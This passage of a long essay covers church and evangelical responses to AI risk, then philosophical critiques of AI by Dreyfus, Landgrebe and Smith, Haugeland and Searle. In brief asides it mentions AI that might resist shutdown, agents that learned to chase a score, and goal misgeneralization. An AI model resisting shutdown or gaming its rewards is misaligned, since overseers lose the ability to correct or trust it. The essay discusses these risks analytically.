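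A more practical project came out of the same meeting. Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, invited other faiths to help evaluate how accurately and respectfully AI models portray religious believers. Deseret News (2025) reported that computer scientists at Brigham Young University were building a test for this and would work with colleagues at Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva University. Such a test gives people outside the companies some say in how models behave, as Leo later asked in paragraph 107, but it cannot detect whether a model would resist being shut down.

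In July 2026, about 200 people, including 30 Nobel laureates and some 20 AI researchers, signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons at a meeting hosted by the Vatican. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that the organizers presented it as an application of the encyclical. The signatories warned that AI in nuclear command systems could displace human judgment during a crisis. The physicist Brian Schmidt said the Vatican brought a larger audience, since he might reach a million people but the pope could reach two billion.

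In September, the risk of human extinction from AI entered ordinary church news. Evangelical opinion had shifted by then, as Russell Moore's career illustrates. Moore, apparently no relation to Johnnie Moore, led the Southern Baptists' policy arm when it published its 2019 statement on AI, which was unafraid in tone. Moore (2026) asked in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* why so few people cared that the heads of the leading companies thought their systems were almost beyond human control.

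Two weeks later, on a flight back from France, journalists asked the pope about the warnings. He said he was not in panic mode, but that the experts' concerns were not "fake news". OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) quotes him as wanting to ensure that AI never reaches a point where it could "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation". This is a plainer statement of the risk than any in the encyclical's chapter on AI.

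On October 30 Leo addressed a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life organized with the Future of Life Institute. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, two of the best-known advocates of limits on advanced AI, took part. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists his main points, including that the future of AI is not predetermined, that machines are tools and not persons, and that people must never delegate certain decisions, above all those about life, freedom and the use of force.

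Leo also rejected proposals to give AI systems legal personhood, arguing that people harmed by a machine would be left to "confront a faceless entity". This argument does not depend on whether machines have minds, so it would hold even if paragraph 99 were wrong. Courts already treat corporations as legal persons, although nobody thinks they feel anything, and critics of corporate law make the same complaint about managers who hide behind the firm.

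### Limits on machines that do not think

Churches can consistently deny that AI thinks and still fear that it will outwit everyone, because a machine's plans can succeed whether or not it understands them. Ross's followers can worry about AI for the same reason. The argument in paragraph 45 of the Vatican note requires only that systems learn in ways their developers cannot fully follow.

Denying that machines have minds gives the churches another reason to limit AI. A machine without a conscience cannot be answerable for what it does, and nobody can appeal to its mercy. As people hand over more decisions, more decisions are made for which no one is answerable. Someone who believed that AI systems were wise moral agents, by contrast, might be willing to let them govern.

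Leo and the signatories in Rome use the word "tool" differently. When Leo calls machines tools, he means that they are not persons, which he thinks will always be true. The signatories wrote that AI can serve humanity only by *remaining* a tool, which implies that it could stop being one. They were talking about control, so an autonomous agent pursuing its own course would no longer be a tool in their sense, even if it had no inner life. Readers who miss the difference may take the pope's statement as a reassurance that machines will stay obedient by nature, although a month earlier he had spoken of looking for ways to keep AI from destroying humanity.

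### Objections from believers

Some Christians think the churches have listened too much to the industry. Milla Ling-Davies interviewed several British scientists and ministers for Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI race to slow down. Gavin Merrifield of Christians in Science was "a little cynical" about companies that become cautious just as their investments begin to look shaky. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought talk of extinction was overblown, but he expected AI agents to be capable of catastrophic damage, especially in the hands of evil people.

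Merrifield's suspicion is reasonable, and it applies to the Vatican's choice of speakers as well as to press releases. But the warnings did not start with the companies, as he noted, and the statement in Rome came almost a year before Amodei's essay. Wyatt's position is close to the Vatican's 2025 position and has the same difficulty with attacks that nobody ordered.

David Watts, a biophysicist, went further and called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". He added that machines need electricity, which humanity lived without for millennia, and that rival factions of superintelligent robots would probably destroy one another. Leo agrees that nothing about AI is inevitable, but an avoidable outcome can still be quite likely if nobody acts. Machines' dependence on electricity is a real weakness, but it is less reassuring when hospitals,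 water and food supply depend on it too. A war between superintelligent factions could also harm the people living among them. The forecast of superintelligence doesn't require materialism, only machines that outperform people at most tasks, and a dualist such as Ross could accept that.

*As AI emerges we should not be surprised*, an October 2026 column in Christian Daily International, offers a theological explanation for why laboratories struggle to control their AI systems. It argues that people make generative AI in their own image, so it reflects their faults. This is partly right, since language models do pick up deceit and prejudice from human writing. It explains less well why some agents learned to chase a score, because that behavior comes from how developers reward them and could occur even if the training text had no such faults.

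The investor Peter Thiel, a Christian, has suggested in lectures since 2025 that the Antichrist could come to power by promising people safety from dangers such as AI, and that the result would be a single world government. Leo's request for international institutions would alarm him. But governments have limited nuclear weapons by treaty without merging into one state, and Leo wants local communities to keep their own say (108). Still, a ban on superintelligence would need inspectors with access to data centers everywhere, and Thiel is right that such powers invite abuse.

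Evangelicals may also be wary of the pope because of older objections to the papacy. In June 2026, the Christian Daily International column *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's AI warning* urged them to read him anyway for his biblical view of humanity.

### Objections from outside the churches

Marc Andreessen, who regards talk of existential risk as a kind of religion, also opposes any slowdown. His 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* argues that delay causes deaths that AI would have prevented. Neither Leo nor the evangelicals deny the benefits of AI. The signatories of the letter to Trump asked for cures as quickly as possible and wanted to limit only machines beyond human control. Andreessen's argument is strongest against broad delays to useful tools, and it applies to Leo's paragraph 106 unless someone specifies which uses should wait. Against a limit on uncontrollable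 systems, the argument assumes that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute.

Leo also criticizes transhumanism, the hope of surpassing the human condition through technology, which he finds in some centers of technological power (115). Critics in the industry could call this a caricature of the people who build AI, and the Catholic moral theologian Charles Camosy partly agrees. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, Camosy (2026) accepts that transhumanism has a foothold in Silicon Valley but thinks many people at the AI companies share the church's vision.

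Much of the practical advice does not depend on the belief that people are made in the image of God, which secular readers may not share. McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, reports that the encyclical was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers three months after its release. The argument in paragraph 107 that a few companies should not decide the morality of AI also applies to the churches, so a few bishops should not decide it either. Leo's request for open discussion commits him to accepting that he will lose some of the arguments.

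A more damaging criticism is that the limits are vague. The signatories in Rome did not say what evidence would show that a superintelligence is controllable, who would judge it, how to measure what the public wants, or who would stop a company that went ahead. Leo seems to know this. In October he told the scientists that the ethical principles were already familiar, but institutions able to enforce them, with independent oversight and remedies for harm, were missing. *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he considered finding such institutions the field's most urgent challenge.

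## Skill, body and situation: Dreyfus and the phenomenologists

Half a century before the Vatican's note on AI, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also tied intelligence to bodily life, but without appealing to a soul. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) accepted that engineers could in principle build "an artificial embodied agent" from parts sufficiently like those of a human being, but he doubted that they could do it by programming a digital computer.

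### Skill without rules

Dreyfus took his account of intelligence mainly from two phenomenologists. In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger described a carpenter using a hammer. While the work goes well, she attends to the shelf she is making and does not think of the hammer as an object with a certain weight and shape. She notices it only if it breaks or feels too heavy. Heidegger thought that people first know their surroundings in this practical way, and that the detached study of objects depends on it.

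Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher, put more weight on the body in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). On his view, a thirsty person reaching for a cup opens her hand to the right width on the way, without first working out the distance and sending instructions to her arm. The cup looks within reach because she has an arm that can reach it.

Dreyfus concluded that skilled people do not follow rules, even unconscious ones. In 1986 he and his brother Stuart, a professor of operations research, described how a learner driver begins with rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, and drops them as she gains experience. An expert sees what to do in the traffic and does it. If this is right, a programmer who asks an expert for his rules will get a beginner's rules. That is a fair account of what went wrong with many of the "expert systems" that companies bought in the 1980s, although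 some worked well in narrow fields.

### Four assumptions behind early AI

Dreyfus thought AI researchers stayed optimistic through repeated setbacks because they took four assumptions for granted. He regarded each as a hypothesis that their results might refute.

The *biological assumption* is that the brain processes information with something like on/off switches, a tempting comparison because a neuron either fires or does not. Dreyfus replied that the rate of firing might carry the information, which would make the brain more like a device that uses smoothly varying quantities. He was largely right about neurons, but few AI researchers still relied on this assumption by 1972. His objection also mattered little because a digital computer can approximate smooth quantities very closely.

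The *psychological assumption* is that the mind works on pieces of information according to formal rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, tried to find those rules by recording people as they thought aloud. In one transcript, a chess player first noticed that his opponent's rook had no defender, then worked through possible moves. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) asked how the player had noticed the rook. If the player had unconsciously checked every piece by a fast and accurate method, it was odd that he then switched to a slow and conscious one. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out", and argued that the programs of the day could only count out. This was a good objection to those programs, but it does not show that no computation could zero in.

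The *epistemological assumption* is that all knowledge can be expressed in formal rules, even if nobody follows those rules when acting. A physicist can write equations for how a cyclist stays upright, though no cyclist consults them. Dreyfus answered that someone who applies a rule must judge whether it fits the situation, and that rules for making this judgment would need rules of their own. But this regress stops at a computer's most basic instructions, because its circuits carry them out without having to interpret them. It is still difficult in practice to write instructions that work in situations nobody foresaw.

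Dreyfus's fourth target was the *ontological assumption* that the world consists of separate facts that make sense on their own. A programmer can describe a chair's legs and seat to a computer, but people understand chairs in relation to tired legs, dinner tables, waiting rooms and manners. Dreyfus held that people encounter things as already connected and pick out isolated facts only afterward. His argument is persuasive about how the world seems to people, but it leaves open whether a machine must encounter the world in the same way to act sensibly in it.

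### A trip to nursery school

The frame problem shows why these assumptions caused trouble in practice. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw illustrated their General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s, with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance. A car reduces distance, but his will not start and needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and he can reach the shop by telephone.

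Suppose a program carries out this plan and the shop fits the battery. The program must now update its description of the world. The car works and the father has less money, but the telephone is still where it was. It is also now eleven o'clock, and if the school closes at noon, the trip may be pointless. The rules about batteries don't cover school hours. A programmer could add a rule that does, but she would then need others for snow, a fever and a neighbor who offers a lift. If the program instead reviews everything it knows after each action, it will spend most of its time checking facts that have not changed, such as the location of the telephone.

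Logicians eventually found workable ways to state that things stay as they are unless an action changes them. Dreyfus was interested in the wider and harder problem of telling which facts matter. In 1965 he illustrated it with betting on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past form are usually enough to go on, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarreled with the owner. A program could never finish examining every such possibility, but if it ignored them it would sometimes lose to a sensible person. Dreyfus then quoted Descartes's passage on reason as a universal instrument and said his own conclusion was similar.

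Dreyfus argued that people cope because such facts stay at the fringes of consciousness until one becomes important. This describes the ability well but does not explain it. People also overlook a great deal, and most bettors would never hear about the goldenrod.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* after the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California where his brother worked, hired him to evaluate Newell and Simon's project. According to Brey (2001), he concluded that the project had solved particular types of problem without giving any insight into intelligence. The title compares AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold. Dreyfus also compared them to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon.

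People remember the paper best for what it said about chess. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus reported that in October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. He wrote that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess", though Simon's deadline was only two years away. In 1967, Seymour Papert of MIT arranged a game between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost.

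Critics enjoyed this, and the writer Alvin Toffler repeated the story as if Dreyfus had said that no computer would ever play amateur chess. In a note to the 1972 book, Dreyfus called that a distortion and said his sentence was "simply a correct report of the state of the art at the time". The defense holds for that sentence, which is in the present tense and was about right in 1965.

Dreyfus never ruled out strong chess programs, but he expected them to stall. He wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", although he granted that for chess this was "only a practical objection". A few pages later he argued that a program that judged positions by rules of thumb would have to be either crude or circular, because whether a piece is in danger depends on the whole position. At that point, he said, the program's limits would become "a matter of principle".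 He classed chess and Go among the activities that programmers could capture only to a small extent. In 1972 he thought Greenblatt's program had stopped improving, and said this was what one would expect "given the limitations of digital computers".

In his reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert found "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Papert had a point, because Dreyfus's main reason was that the number of possible continuations grows much faster in chess, and faster computers make that difference less important. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, a scale of counting out that Dreyfus had not imagined.

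Later programs came closer to his description of human play. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, uses a neural network to pick out promising moves and a search to explore them. It beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Dreyfus was right that zeroing in is valuable, but wrong to expect that digital computers could not do it.

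### Simon's forecasts and Dreyfus's

Dreyfus was at his best when checking AI researchers' claims. One leading researcher claimed that a program had discovered a proof in geometry that the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. Dreyfus found that the proof was of an elementary fact about isosceles triangles, and that historians credited it to Pappus, who lived around the year 300. He also examined a 1960 prediction by the designer of a geometry program that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

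The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing the 1972 book in The New York Review of Books, agreed that small early successes had led to overconfidence. AI researchers were less generous, and experts at a RAND meeting called the 1965 paper "sinister" and "dishonest". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating lunch with him when other colleagues at MIT would not.

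The table sets Simon's forecasts of 1957 beside the main forecasts in Dreyfus's paper of 1965.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion within ten years. | Simon | Deep Blue beat the champion thirty years after the deadline. |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. | Simon | None did so by 1967. AI has since settled several famous conjectures, most of them in 2026. |
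| A computer will write music that critics value within ten years. | Simon | None did so by 1967. Critics still argue about AI music. |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs within ten years. | Simon | This came partly true, as Dreyfus admitted in 1972. |
| Chess and Go will yield to programs only to a small extent. | Dreyfus | Programs beat the best players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. |
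| No program on a digital computer will translate natural language with understanding of context, or solve riddles. | Dreyfus | LLMs routinely do both, though critics deny that they understand. |
| No such program will recognize varied and distorted patterns as people do. | Dreyfus | Neural networks did this well by the 2010s. |
| AI as researchers practiced it in 1965 is near its limit. | Dreyfus | Symbolic AI made further progress but never reached everyday common sense. |

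Simon was badly wrong about dates, and Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could eventually do. Dreyfus's defenders can point out that he meant the kind of programs people were writing at the time. He said that major progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing model was the brain. Neural networks partly fit that description, but they run on digital chips. In 1972 Dreyfus acknowledged that a program could simulate a network of neurons, but said this would not be AI as Simon and his colleagues defined it.

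One of Dreyfus's practical suggestions later proved useful. In 1965 he proposed that people and computers work together, with the person finding the interesting part of a chess position and the machine working through the possible moves. Kasparov helped popularize a similar form of chess in 1998, and for some years such teams could beat the best programs. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

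### Neural networks before language models

When neural networks became popular in the late 1980s, Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed the change in method but did not claim victory. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they argued that neural networks were getting "a deserved chance to fail". They suggested that common sense may be a matter of knowing what to do in a vast number of particular cases, rather than a theory. A child who plays with water and sand for years learns how they behave without learning any laws. If common sense works this way, a network that learns from examples has a better chance than a program that follows rules.

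However, a network also has to extend what it learned to new cases, and any set of examples fits more than one pattern. If a network gives an unexpected answer, its designers could equally say that it failed to generalize or that it was following a different pattern all along. This resembles Kripke's question about whether a calculator adds or computes "quus". People usually find the same continuation natural, and the Dreyfus brothers thought this is because people share needs, emotions and bodies. They concluded that a network would need the same, including "vulnerability to injury".

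Dreyfus (1992) kept to this view in a new introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He thought a learning machine could generalize as people do only if it shared enough of their concerns and structure, and that building one was at least as unlikely to succeed as the symbolic approach had been. In the same year the brothers retold a story about an army network that seemed to recognize tanks hidden among trees. It had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones, because the photographers had taken the pictures with tanks and those without on different days. Nobody has confirmed that this happened, but researchers have since documented many similar failures.

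By 2007 several researchers had tried to build what Dreyfus called Heideggerian AI, systems that respond directly to their surroundings without an internal model of the world. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) praised the researchers but rejected their results. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had built insect-like robots that used the world as its own best model, but Dreyfus objected that they responded only to a fixed set of features and did not learn. He thought Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman that played a video game, had the same defect.

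Dreyfus put more hope in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had studied how rabbits recognize smells. Freeman found that learning a new smell changed the patterns of brain activity for the old ones, so all of the animal's past experience affected each response. Dreyfus thought a computer model of such a brain might avoid the frame problem, but only if it also had something like a human body and human needs. He did not expect anyone to build one, and in the same year he said of his opponents, "I figure I won and it's over."

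### Did language models prove him right?

Dreyfus died in April 2017, less than two months before researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. Some people have since claimed that these models prove him right, and others that they prove him wrong.

Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* presents learning from examples as the approach Dreyfus recommended. Programmers could not write rules that would pick out every strawberry, but they succeeded by showing a network many examples. The same happened with language, and nobody can extract a complete set of rules from a trained LLM. In this respect, the Dreyfus brothers' account of common sense comes close to describing a trained model.

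LLMs can also handle the horse race example. At each step, a transformer calculates how much every earlier word should affect the next one. If a user mentions that the favorite is allergic to goldenrod and that the meadow by the track is in bloom, a current model will usually take this into account, though no programmer wrote a rule connecting pollen with racing. What the model learned in training affects every calculation at once, so it doesn't have to search a list of possibly relevant facts. This roughly matches what Dreyfus called the fringe of consciousness.

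Besides denying that rules would work, Dreyfus and his brother held that a network would need a humanlike body and humanlike needs before it shared people's sense of what is appropriate. An LLM has neither and learns mostly from text. It can still explain why nobody should carry a full bowl of soup upstairs while holding a toddler's hand, and similar models long ago solved most of the Winograd schemas, short puzzles that researchers designed to test common sense. The brothers' requirement has therefore failed as a claim about what a machine without a body could do with language.

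Dreyfus's defenders reasonably reply that people with bodies wrote the text that language models learn from. A model's text can include the fact that hot soup burns because people burned themselves and wrote about it. This may well explain where the common sense came from, and it suggests that someone needed a body to acquire it. But it also implies that a machine can get much of the benefit secondhand, which Dreyfus did not anticipate.

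Judging by his record, Dreyfus seems to have been right about symbolic AI, for roughly the reasons he gave, and wrong about how much a machine could learn without a body. The claim that an LLM does not understand what it writes, because nothing matters to it, concerns its mind and needs a separate argument.

### Robots in 2026

Machines learned to discuss philosophy before they learned to handle objects, which is the opposite of what we should expect if intelligence depends on bodily skill. In late 2026, AI can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but no robot can go into an unfamiliar house and do everything a competent cleaner does.

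Robots have still improved a great deal, largely because engineers stopped writing rules for them too. Many now use networks trained on images, text and recorded movements. The better ones can fold laundry or clear a table in an unfamiliar room, though more slowly and less reliably than a person. In 1972 Dreyfus remarked that the machines AI researchers hoped to build would not need to be able to "get across a busy street". Driverless taxis now cross busy streets every day in several American and Chinese cities, and remote staff advise them when a scene is confusing.

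Phenomenologists can take the fact that machines write better than they do housework as evidence that bodily skill is a separate ability that nobody can learn from books. This is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation. The internet holds trillions of words but very few records of how hard a hand should grip a wet glass. If robots catch up as such recordings accumulate, the problem was a shortage of data. Driverless cars already count against the stronger claim that a machine needs vulnerability and desires to act well in traffic, since they have sensors and wheels but no fear or desires.

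### Landgrebe and Smith: minds as complex systems

A more recent book reaches a stronger conclusion than Dreyfus did. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at Buffalo who has written extensively on Husserl and early phenomenology, published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. The argument of Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, has three steps:

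1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets the model run on a computer.
3. So no computer can equal or exceed human intelligence.

They distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. An airplane is complicated, but the same equations describe it on every flight. A nervous system constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts alter one another, and each experience changes what it will do next, so equations or data that fit it at one time may not fit it later. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming these barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus.

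Landgrebe and Smith apply this to conversation. They argue that each remark changes what both speakers know and want, so past conversations are not a representative sample of future ones, and a machine that learns from past ones will eventually fail. They therefore expected machines not to master human language.

Their description of conversation is accurate, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A machine would have to model the brain only if that were the sole way to match what the brain does, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain. In conversation, a machine needs only a reply that fits, and there are usually many, so it does not have to predict what a particular person would say. Language models already do this well enough to pass for people in the short games of Jones and Bergen. Their mathematics is mostly linear algebra and calculus, which engineers already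 had.

Landgrebe and Smith could correctly reply that a chat with a stranger is much easier than a marriage or a year of negotiations, and nobody has yet tested a machine on anything like the latter two. But they claimed that the barrier is mathematical, and a mathematical barrier should not keep receding as developers train larger networks.

In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) still hold that artificial general intelligence is "for mathematical reasons impossible" and say that their arguments already apply to LLMs. The arguments apply in the sense that LLMs do not model a brain and still lack some ordinary human abilities, but neither fact shows that the same will always be true of later systems.

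The book's subtitle is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and people who doubt that AI could be dangerous came to use it as a reference. A contestant in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* chose it after looking for the best book-length argument against an imminent AI catastrophe. But the book supports that conclusion no better than the Gödel argument does, because a machine can do serious harm without matching people in every respect.

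### Caring and judgment

John Haugeland, a philosopher who studied with Dreyfus, made the objection about needs in 1979, when he wrote that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that readers can see what is at stake for the characters in a story, and so understand it, only if they know what it is to be ashamed, to risk something or to let a friend down. He later argued that even factual thought depends on commitment. A scientist who gets an impossible result has to care enough about the truth to check her instruments or give up her theory.

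Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher who drew heavily on Haugeland, developed this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning" and contrasted it with "judgment", which he took to involve ethical commitment and responsibility to the world as it is. He admired neural networks and thought their success showed that symbolic AI had been wrong to assume the world comes divided into neat objects. But he held that a system has judgment only if it can distinguish its representation of a thing from the thing itself and treat a mismatch as its own failure.

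His practical conclusion was that people should not give reckoning systems work that needs judgment. This moral claim rests on a claim about minds, and it can hold even if a system performs impressively. A system might match a doctor's diagnoses for years and still lack any concern for the patient when something unprecedented happens. The argument's weakness is that it is hard to say what this concern would add if the machine also handled unprecedented cases well. Human judges and doctors who don't care are common enough, and hospitals deal with such doctors through training, supervision and penalties, which depend more on what a doctor does than on what she feels.

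Language models' mistakes seem at first to support this school. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue in pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. The system reproduced the words but missed the situation, in which someone was joking. In the same year, researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some of the best models of the time subtracted those five. A phenomenologist would say that the models did not understand the purpose of counting fruit.

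If that diagnosis is right, such errors will persist until machines have a stake in the world. Newer models seldom get either example wrong, though they still make other mistakes of this type. Confident false answers also have a more ordinary cause. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that models learn to guess because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Students also guess on such tests, so having a body and feelings does not by itself prevent guessing.

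### Control and the wrong lesson

Dreyfus dismissed an early warning about AI risk. In 1968 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that machines might soon improve their own ability to solve problems, and that it might be hard to build a reliable "governor" to restrain them. In 1972 Dreyfus cited this as another exaggeration from a field whose programs could barely play chess. He was right that the danger was not close, but his argument depended on the failures of the machines of his time, so it offers no reassurance about machines that work.

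Phenomenologists have written little about AI alignment by name, but much of their work bears on it. If nobody can list the rules of common sense, nobody can list everything people value either, and an AI system that pursues an incomplete list may do something its designers would have forbidden had they thought of it. Many alignment researchers agree, which is one reason developers train models on examples of good and bad behavior rather than relying on written rules alone.

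The Dreyfus brothers' argument about generalization then applies to that training, much as the quus puzzle does. Alignment researchers call the problem goal misgeneralization, and the brothers described its logic in 1988, when neural networks could do very little.

Their remedy is much less convincing. Human beings share bodies, needs and emotions, and they still lie to one another and start wars. Giving a machine needs could also make it harder to control, because a machine that feared injury, as the brothers thought a humanlike intelligence must, would have a reason to resist being turned off, unlike a chess program.

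## Symbols without meaning: Searle's room and the octopus

John Searle, who taught philosophy alongside Dreyfus at Berkeley, argued in 1980 that a computer could converse perfectly and still understand nothing. He did not predict which tasks computers would fail at. Forty years later, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller took up his idea and added a prediction of failure. Their prediction has held up badly, while the standing of Searle's argument has changed little.

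### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about programs like those Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people would infer that he did not eat it. Schank's program could draw the same conclusion because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle did not object to using such programs as tools for studying the mind, which he called "weak AI". He objected to "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands.

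He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language he could not read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives others, and he recognizes the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside are sending in stories and questions, and what he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". His reasoning runs as follows:

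1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. A person could follow any such program for Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.
4. Human brains do produce understanding, through their physical properties.
5. So any machine that understands must have physical powers equal to those of the brain, and a program alone cannot supply them.

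Understanding here is a case of intentionality, the property by which a thought or sentence is about something. To Searle, the English word "hamburger" is about hamburgers, while the Chinese word is a squiggle that comes before another squiggle.

In the second step, Searle grants that the machine answers perfectly, so no language model can refute the argument by performing well. Nobody writes an LLM's rules by hand, but that makes no difference to Searle, because a person with enough paper and time could do the model's arithmetic without knowing what it was about. He agreed that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, people would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, but he thought they should stop once they learned that a program explained everything it did.

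### Biological naturalism

Searle rejected dualism, though his conclusion can sound like a dualist's. He said that a machine could obviously think, since people are machines that do. He later called his view biological naturalism, which holds that brains cause minds through their chemistry and structure, as leaves cause photosynthesis. A simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, and a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet, so he saw no reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything. He allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might also have minds, and regarded this as an empirical question.

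Searle answered the charge of dualism by making it against his opponents. He argued that if the mind is a program, it could run on silicon, on water pipes or on "a Cartesian mental substance", so the brain hardly matters. He was right that functionalists think the material is unimportant. But a pattern can be entirely physical without belonging to one material, just as a chess game is the same whether the pieces are wood or plastic.

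The comparison with rainstorms is also circular. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated addition does produce the sum, and the dispute is about which of these understanding resembles. Searle would have agreed with Ross that a calculator adds only in the sense that its users interpret it as adding.

David Chalmers questioned the first step of Searle's argument with an analogy. A recipe is a list of instructions and is not crumbly, but a cake baked from it can be. In the same way, a program on paper may be pure form, while a computer running it is a physical object in which voltages cause other voltages. Searle replied to arguments of this kind that the physical details vary from one computer to another, so they cannot belong to the program. That is true, but the pattern of causes stays the same, and functionalists think the pattern is what matters. Searle never identified the powers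 of the brain that he thought computers lack, so nobody can check whether a chip has them.

### Replies about systems, robots and brains

The most common objection is that the man is only one part of the room, which also contains the rules, the symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do every calculation in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

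This reply assumes that no system within a person can understand something the person does not. Patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the halves of the brain give reason to doubt this. Such a patient's left hand can sometimes pick out an object that the patient denies having seen, so one brain can contain a process that registers something the speaker does not. The man's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't settle whether the room understands it, though these cases don't show that it does.

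The intuition also depends on a misleading picture of a man shuffling slips of paper. Someone who did one multiplication a second would need about three thousand years to produce a single word fragment from a model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers, and people's feelings about the man may be a poor guide to a process on that scale. However, a defender of Searle can fairly ask why more slips or faster shuffling should make a difference in kind.

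Another objection is that the room has no contact with the world. If the computer were put in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols would connect to real hamburgers. Searle replied that the man could be inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives would come from the camera, and some that he sends out would move the legs, but he wouldn't know this. The same reply applies to the models of 2026 that accept photographs, because a picture also reaches the network as numbers. Searle thought, with some justification, that the robot objection gave up strong AI, since it implies that a program needs something outside itself.

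The brain simulation objection is harder for Searle to answer. Suppose a program copies every nerve signal in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined a man carrying out the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But no single nerve cell understands Chinese, though the brain does, so finding no understanding in the parts is not evidence that the whole lacks it. Searle answered that the brain has the right causal powers and the pipes do not. That answer comes from his view of biology, and the thought experiment adds little support for it.

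### The octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that someone who knows no Chinese could never learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He called the problem of connecting words to the things they refer to the symbol grounding problem. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied it to systems that learn from text.

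Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker wants to get across by using e. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Intents are about things outside language, so a learner given only expressions sees e but not i. Bender and Koller conclude that such a learner cannot work out i, no matter how much text it has.

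In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English at first and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

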